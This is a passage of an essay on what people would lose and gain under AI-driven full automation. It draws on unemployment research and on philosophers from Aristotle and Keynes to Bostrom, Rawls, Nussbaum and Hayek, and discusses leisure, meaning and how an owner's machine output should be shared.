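Vivalt and colleagues conclude that other productive activities did not make up for the lost work. That seems right about output, though Spencer would object that leisure doesn't have to be productive to be worth having. The wellbeing gain also faded, which is more troubling for anyone who thinks money is enough, although recipients knew the payments would end. Hardly anyone could give up work for three years on $12,000 a year, so the trial shows how people behave when they need work slightly less.

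### Falling below a norm

None of these groups lived in a world where nobody needed to work. Unemployed people today have lost their jobs while most of their neighbours still have theirs, and part of the pain comes from that comparison.

The best evidence that people lose more than pay when they lose work comes from unemployed people who reach retirement age. Their days don't change and their income hardly does. The main change is that they and others see them as retired rather than unemployed. In a German study, their satisfaction with life rose significantly. Across Europe, depression fell by 23 percent when unemployed people passed the age for early retirement.

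If everybody stopped working, the stigma might disappear. A British study found that unemployment hurts people less when their partner is also out of work, or when many people of the same sex in their region are. A generous basic income could have a similar effect. Spencer expects it to reduce the guilt of not working, but doubts that it would remove the wish for meaningful work.

Marienthal is a reason for caution, because most families there were unemployed together and became apathetic anyway. They were poor, though, and the rest of Austria still expected people to work. Chan and colleagues also mention that job loss raises the risk of death more where unemployment is already high.

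A world without jobs could also be worse than today's evidence suggests. A retired teacher feels she has earned her rest, but someone who had never worked couldn't feel that way. An unemployed welder can hope for another job. Lottery winners who quit can still go back to work, or help somewhere that needs them, so they haven't lost the chance to contribute.

A period when AI has taken only some jobs could be harder on people than either today or a world without jobs, because the norm that adults should work would survive while more people failed to meet it. Unemployment may do the most lasting harm when it comes in youth, and American payroll records already show young workers losing ground in the occupations most exposed to AI.

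### Bad jobs and too much meaning

Many jobs offer little besides pay that people would miss. Gheaus and Herzog themselves list work that is dull, dangerous, lonely or run by domineering bosses, and they argue that avoiding such work takes priority over distributing good work. The argument against full automation is much stronger for a furniture maker than for someone who packs boxes under time pressure.

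People can also replace some of what a good job gives them with a small amount of activity. Older people who volunteer for an hour a week tend to be healthier and more satisfied, though this may be partly because healthier people volunteer more. Volunteering for more than two hours a week adds little. Caring for others helps up to a point. Grandparents who babysit occasionally generally do well, but those who raise their grandchildren often suffer from the strain.

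Governments could also create jobs. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which hired young American men for environmental work during the Great Depression, added about a year to their lives and 4.6 percent to their lifetime earnings. In the Gulf states, where most employed citizens have worked for the government, public employees report being happier than private ones. But the public jobs also paid better and were less demanding. After oil prices fell in the 2010s, governments cut subsidies and often repressed public protest. People who depended on the state for both work and income had little bargaining power.

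Spencer prefers less and better work to no work. Machines would do the drudgery, hours would shrink, and workers would help decide how firms use technology, through works councils or by owning the firms. This fits the evidence well, since even rich lottery winners tend to cut their hours rather than quit. Under full automation, firms would need no human labor, so Spencer's proposal would be possible only if people deliberately kept some work for themselves.

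In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Tyler Cowen (2026) predicted a "surfeit of meaning" that would exhaust people. He thinks they will have to rebuild nearly every institution around AI, from universities to governments, and that this will take much longer than a year or two. Americans needed about forty years to make the best use of electricity. He foresees many jobs in gathering data for AI, taking part in experiments and helping other countries adopt the technology, and he says AI has made him busier.

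Cowen doesn't expect mass unemployment, so he disagrees with Barnett and colleagues about what will happen more than he disagrees with Gheaus and Herzog about what people would lose. Nearly all his examples of meaning are of useful work. He was also speaking to people who love their jobs, and he predicts that about two-thirds of London's comfortable, rule-following professionals will be "toast" within 20 to 25 years. These professionals may find the period dramatic but not meaningful. He expects more leisure eventually, but at 64 he doubts he will live to see it.

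Cowen's most useful suggestion for a world of full automation is that people will go on debating who should hold power and why, even though he expects AI to become better at it than they are. A citizen who argues about how her town should spend its money is doing something for others that she can't hand over to a machine without giving up her say.

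## What ends have philosophers proposed for an economy without work?

The barista living on a lifelong dividend has lost some things that money can't replace, but she has also gained forty free hours a week. Philosophers were debating what free time is for long before anyone could automate a café, and several have described lives without paid work that they think would be better than ours.

### The shuttle that weaves by itself

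In *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle imagined a weaver's shuttle that moved without a hand to guide it. If tools could do that, he wrote, master craftsmen would need no servants and masters would need no slaves. He was explaining why households needed slaves, since shuttles don't move by themselves, and he went on to argue that some people are slaves by nature. The World Economic Forum's *In the age of automation, we need to rethink well-being after work* overstates this passage when it says he foresaw a future in which "mechanical slaves" did the work of real ones.

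Aristotle's view of leisure has lasted better. He held that people work in order to have leisure, just as they fight wars in order to have peace. Leisure, for him, was for things worth doing for their own sake, such as music, which Greek parents had their sons learn although it was no help in making money or running a household. He distinguished leisure from rest and amusement, which he compared to medicine because they make tired people fit for work again.

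Aristotle also thought that leisure takes more character than work, because hardship forces people to behave and comfort doesn't. He argued that Sparta declined after winning an empire because it had trained its citizens for war and never taught them how to live in peace. A plan for full automation that covers only production likewise leaves out how people will learn to live without work.

Critics can object that only some people would have had this leisure. In Aristotle's ideal city, citizens don't farm or trade, because such work leaves no time for politics. He preferred that the farmers be slaves with too little spirit to revolt. His defenders can reply that machines could now replace the slaves, which his remark about the shuttle allows. But then everybody would need what his citizens had, including property. Each citizen would own two plots of land, and public land would pay for common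 meals and worship. Aristotle wanted no citizen to go without food, and he didn't rely on wages to ensure this.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) predicted that living standards in rich countries would rise between fourfold and eightfold in a hundred years, and thought everybody there might then live mostly at leisure. He distinguished absolute needs, such as food, which we feel whatever other people have, from relative needs, which we feel only because meeting them would put us above others. He thought relative needs might never end, but expected people to satisfy the absolute ones and then turn to living "wisely and agreeably and well". Most people would still want a little work, so he suggested sharing out what remained in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

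The income forecast has already come true. Output per person is roughly six times its 1930 level in the United States and between four and five times in Britain. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) says Western prosperity is far above the forecast, which is true of Norway, with its oil, but not of Britain.

The forecast for hours has not come true. American full-time employees worked about 47 hours a week around 1930. American workers now average about 1,800 hours a year, or 35 a week over all 52 weeks, and German workers about 1,340, or 26. These averages include holidays and part-time jobs, so the normal full-time week has fallen by less than these figures suggest.

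Keynes's forecast of a 15-hour work week looks more accurate if you average hours over a whole life. Someone who works average German hours from age 23 to 65 averages 18 hours a week between the ages of 20 and 80. People have taken much of their extra leisure as retirement.

On average, Americans could also have afforded Keynes's fifteen-hour week, since working it at today's average hourly income would still leave them about 2.6 times as rich as in 1930. BI Norwegian Business School thinks Keynes misjudged how people would use their wealth, and points to relative needs such as status. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* (2012) attributes the long hours to distribution, because hours stopped falling in the 1980s and the well-off took most of the later gains. Each explanation fits different people. A lawyer who could live on two days' pay but works full-time may well be competing with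 other lawyers. A barista on $16 an hour would earn about $12,500 a year working fifteen hours a week, which isn't enough to live on.

Keynes was uneasy about the leisure he predicted. He thought most rich people of his day who had no duties had "failed disastrously" at filling their time, and he expected something like a general nervous breakdown. Spencer complains that Keynes saw work only as a burden, which is a little unfair, since Keynes wrote that everybody would need some work to be content. But Keynes proposed little beyond "mild preparations" and experiments in the art of living. Aristotle was more specific and wanted schools to teach people how to use leisure.

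Keynes distinguished wanting money for what it buys from wanting to have it, and expected later generations to treat the second as a kind of illness. He wrote that a man who always looks to the future doesn't love his cat, only his cat's kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens. A fund that reinvests everything and never spends puts off the use of money in the same way, with no purpose beyond having more of it.

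Keynes also thought that society should put up with avarice for at least another hundred years, because greed would make everybody rich. The founders of Mechanize could cite this argument. But it is hard to know when to stop accumulating, and Keynes illustrated this with a story by Lewis Carroll. A professor owes his tailor £2,000 and offers to double it if the tailor waits a year. The tailor agrees every year and never gets paid. If machines return 20 percent a year, the argument for reinvesting is as good next year as this year. Keynes did give one good reason for rich people to keep accumulating after they have enough, which is that other people still don't have enough.

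### A life of games

John Danaher, who teaches law at the University of Galway, welcomes the end of paid work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, even if they enjoy it. He defines work as anything people do for pay or in the hope of pay, so cooking for your children doesn't count. He objects to the conditions of work, such as insecure contracts, domineering employers and jobs that spread into the evening, which a worker can't fix by herself even if she likes her job.

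Danaher is much less happy about machines taking over life outside work. In *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, an interview with the podcaster Luke Robert Mason, he argued that people find meaning partly in making a difference, and that a machine that acts for you cuts the link between what you do and what happens. His example is the film *WALL-E*, in which people float in chairs, eating and watching screens, while robots run the ship. He also worries that machines will manipulate people, monopolise their attention and make the world harder to understand.

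People might stay relevant by merging with machines, for instance through brain implants. Danaher takes this idea seriously but rejects it because people with implants would still compete for jobs, with all the faults of jobs today, and would depend on machines even more.

The philosopher John Danaher prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people spend their lives on games, invention and exploration where little of practical importance is at stake. It doesn't require a headset, since chess is also virtual in his sense. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Games can therefore survive full automation, because players want the challenge that a robot would remove. People can also choose different games, so nobody has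 to impose one idea of the good life on everyone else.

Danaher (2019), in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, acknowledges the objection that a life of games would be selfish and impoverished. A surgeon who gives up medicine for chess seems to be letting people down, but her patients lose nothing if a machine operates better than she does, and games still have team-mates, friendships and rules of fair play. This reply is weaker when automation is incomplete. According to a review of the book by Michael Pitts, Danaher thinks that between 10 and 40 percent of people might still have jobs. Those people would want to know why they should work while everyone else plays, and would probably accept only higher pay as an answer.

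Pitts also asks who would own the virtual worlds. Danaher's own fears about manipulation and attention apply here, because a company that ran the game people lived for could raise the price or make the game addictive. The danger depends on the game, since a village football league needs only a field and a ball.

Someone who studies chess for thirty years because she finds it beautiful is doing something much closer to music, which Aristotle thought worth pursuing for its own sake, than to amusement, which he compared to a medicine for the strain of work. Aristotle himself might have dismissed such pursuits as amusement.

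### When even practice is unnecessary

Danaher's players still have to practise, but in *Deep Utopia* (2024) Nick Bostrom imagines a world where even practice is unnecessary. He supposes that technology has gone as far as it can and that people have solved their political problems. In this world, a drug keeps people fit without exercise, a machine puts French directly into their heads, and a robot looks after a baby better than its parents can. Bostrom calls the loss of jobs shallow redundancy and the loss of the need for almost any effort deep redundancy. People who plan to spend their retirement getting fit and learning languages have an answer only to shallow redundancy.

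He replies first that a solved world could contain enormous pleasure, which he thinks philosophers are too quick to sneer at. People could also take that pleasure in things that deserve it, such as beauty or understanding, and do things simply because they liked doing them. They could adopt goals to have something to strive for, as a marathon runner does. Finally, some purposes come from other people and from tradition, and no machine can fulfil them for you. If a woman asks her father to write a speech for her wedding, a machine could write a better one, but she asked for a speech by her father.

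One objection is that a goal you set yourself is hollow because you can drop it as soon as it gets difficult. This is a problem for the solitary marathon runner, less of one for someone who has promised to run with friends, and hardly one for the father, who can't release himself from his daughter's request. So Bostrom's case is strongest where it relies on people wanting things from each other. It is harder to judge how much of a life such goals could fill. Most people now spend far more time on tasks that any competent person could do than on tasks that only they can do, and only the second kind would remain in a solved world.

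Bostrom asks what people would live for once wealth had been shared sensibly. He leaves open what sensible sharing would be, which is the subject of most theories of economic justice.

### What does an economy owe people?

Suppose instead that machines in the ten-person economy produce 1,000 a year and one person owns all of them. The government takes 450 from the owner, leaving 550, and pays 50 to each of the other nine, who used to live on 6.4. Their income is now nearly eight times as high, at the top of Keynes's range, but they own no productive assets.

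Utilitarians judge an outcome by adding up everybody's wellbeing. They count each person equally, whereas a market gives more weight to richer people. They would greatly prefer this outcome to the old economy, but would still want more redistribution because, on the earlier assumption about income and wellbeing, an extra dollar does eleven times as much good for one of the nine as for the owner. They would stop raising taxes when further increases began to do more harm through lost output than good through redistribution.

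A utilitarian cares whether the payments will last, but not who owns the machines as such. Suppose the nine could instead have a safe income of 40 from machines of their own. On the same assumption, a payment of 50 with a one in ten chance of falling to 5 is worth no more than the safe 40. A utilitarian who thinks the chance is higher should prefer ownership, even at the lower income.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that what matters is having enough, and that having the same as others doesn't matter in itself. In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) he described a case like one in which ten people each need five doses of a medicine to live, and there are forty doses. If they share equally, each gets four and they all die, but unequal shares could save eight. Frankfurt would not object to the owner's 550 if 50 is enough for a good life. But access to some things depends on what others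 can pay. If the owner outbids the nine for every house near a school or a beach, 50 may stop being enough, and then the gap matters even under Frankfurt's theory.

Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and Nobel laureate, argued that we should measure people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, rather than their money. Someone who uses a wheelchair may need more money than her neighbour to get to the same places. A person who is fasting may eat as little as one who is starving, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed this idea into a list of ten capabilities that she argued every society should secure up to a decent level.

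With 50 each and good hospitals, the nine would do well on health, education and play, all of which are on Nussbaum's list in some form. They would do badly on another item, control over one's surroundings, by which she means taking part in politics, being able to hold property and being able to look for work on equal terms with others. Critics say that such a list imposes one view of the good life, and Sen refused to fix a list, preferring to leave it to public debate. Nussbaum answers that she is listing opportunities, such as voting, which people may choose not to use.

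John Rawls would reject the outcome. It is close to what he called welfare-state capitalism in *Justice as Fairness* (2001), where a small class owns nearly all the means of production and the state tops up everyone else's income afterwards. He preferred a property-owning democracy, which spreads capital and education widely at the start. His main reason was that very wealthy people can buy political influence, so the nine would have much less power than the owner even with equal votes. Rawls ranked basic political liberties above income, so he would choose the economy in which the nine own machines and get 40 over the one that pays them 50, even if the payments were certain to continue.

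*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but extreme version of what Rawls feared, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. The practical objection to Rawls is that widely spread ownership tends to become concentrated. Rawls relied partly on inheritance taxes to counter this. Another way would be the shares Milanovic considered, which citizens would have no right to resell.

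Rawls wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu should have to support themselves. That made sense when somebody else would have had to work to feed them. Under full automation nobody would have to, so his reason for refusing to support them would disappear.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that the aim of equality is to end relationships in which some people dominate or look down on others. By this test, the outcome has one great advantage, which is that none of the nine has a boss. Anderson has compared the power of employers to that of dictators. Whether the outcome passes overall depends on how the payments work. If they are a legal right, like a state pension, the nine can criticize the owner and the government without risking their income. If an official can stop the payments, that official has power over the nine, as a boss would.

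| Theory | Judgement of the outcome | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest total wellbeing | Good, though more sharing would be better | A serious risk that payments stop |
| Enough for everyone (Frankfurt) | Acceptable | The owner pricing the nine out of something they need |
| Capabilities (Sen, Nussbaum) | Good on health and play, poor on control | A real say in politics and some property |
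| Property-owning democracy (Rawls) | Unjust | Spreading ownership of the machines |
| Standing as equals (Anderson) | Depends on who can stop the payments | A secure legal right to them |

All of these theories imply that it would be wrong to leave the nine with nothing. Much of their disagreement over ownership is about facts. If the owner's wealth gives the owner the power to end the payments, utilitarians and Frankfurt have reason to side with Rawls, since the nine could not be sure of having enough next year. Rawls would object even if the payments were safe, but he would then have to persuade the nine to accept a fifth less income in exchange for more political power.

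### Lighter work, and prosperity without growth

Spencer's case for using AI to lighten work is partly a reply to Acemoglu and Johnson. He thinks their focus on keeping people in good jobs leads them to overlook that people might also like more time off. In his view, even "so-so" automation, which saves a firm almost nothing, can be worth having if it takes over the worst tasks and shortens the working day.

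The difficulty is who gets the time that machines save. Suppose a café has four baristas who each work 40 hours a week, and a machine takes over 40 of the 160 hours. The owner can dismiss one barista or have all four work 30 hours. If weekly pay stays the same, the shorter week saves the owner nothing, and if hourly pay stays the same, each barista loses a quarter of her income. An owner who wants profit will dismiss somebody. If the baristas owned the café, they would probably choose the shorter week, which is one reason Spencer favours worker ownership.

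In *Building The New Equilibrium Economy* (2026), Philipp Humm, an artist and former technology executive, makes a similar argument about whole countries. He wants governments to aim for the greatest prosperity instead of the greatest growth, and he points out a contradiction in what they do now. South Korea, where women have about 0.75 children on average, spends tens of billions a year to encourage births, partly to keep up its workforce. It also has more than 1,000 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, the most in the world, and is investing in machines that need even fewer people. Humm asks whether a shrinking population and automation might suit each other.

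The arithmetic supports his argument. If a country's population fell by 30 percent and its output by only 10 percent, each person would have about 29 percent more on average. A government that cared about growth would call this a disaster, and the smaller economy would still have to repay old debts and pay promised pensions. The larger problem is that the owners of the robots could receive the whole gain. Prosperity is a better aim than growth only if somebody specifies who should prosper.

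The World Economic Forum essay adds that prosperity also has to be prosperity in something. If firms can persuade people to want whatever they sell, nobody will ever have enough, and machines will only produce more things to want. The essay concludes that automation should aim at a defined idea of wellbeing.

### An economy with no single end

Many liberals would say that an economy should have no defined end. Aristotle thought that the whole city had one end, that every child should therefore have the same education, and that no citizen belonged to himself. Few people now would want to live in such a city. People disagree about religion, family and what is worth doing with a life, and a government that chose one answer would have to force it on everybody who preferred another.

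The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known version of this reply in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*. Like the defenders of consumer sovereignty, he thought a market did not need an agreed purpose. A devout dairy farmer can sell milk to a café full of atheists while each side pursues its own plans. On this view, asking what the automated economy is for wrongly treats it as a company with a mission.

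The main objection to the liberal view is the World Economic Forum essay's worry about manufactured wants, which Perrier thinks AI could make common. Liberals can answer it with laws against deception and with good schools, and they can fairly add that a ministry of wellbeing might manipulate people too. This answer seems right, if incomplete, because we shouldn't have to settle the purpose of everyone's life to decide how to run a company.

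But people need means to pursue their own ends. Until now most of them have earned those means as wages, so liberals could leave the matter largely to the labour market and look after the exceptions. Hayek himself supported a minimum income for people who couldn't earn enough in the market. Under full automation, nearly everybody except the owners would be in that position. Most people would live mainly on a payment he meant for a few, and how many of them could pursue their own ends would depend on its size.

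Income may not be enough either, because the owner in the ten-person economy still decides how the machines are used. Suppose one of the others wants to open a café with human baristas because she likes making coffee for people and some of her neighbours like her to make it. She can buy the beans with her 50, but she also needs a room and an espresso machine. If one person owns all the machines, she can have these only if that person agrees.
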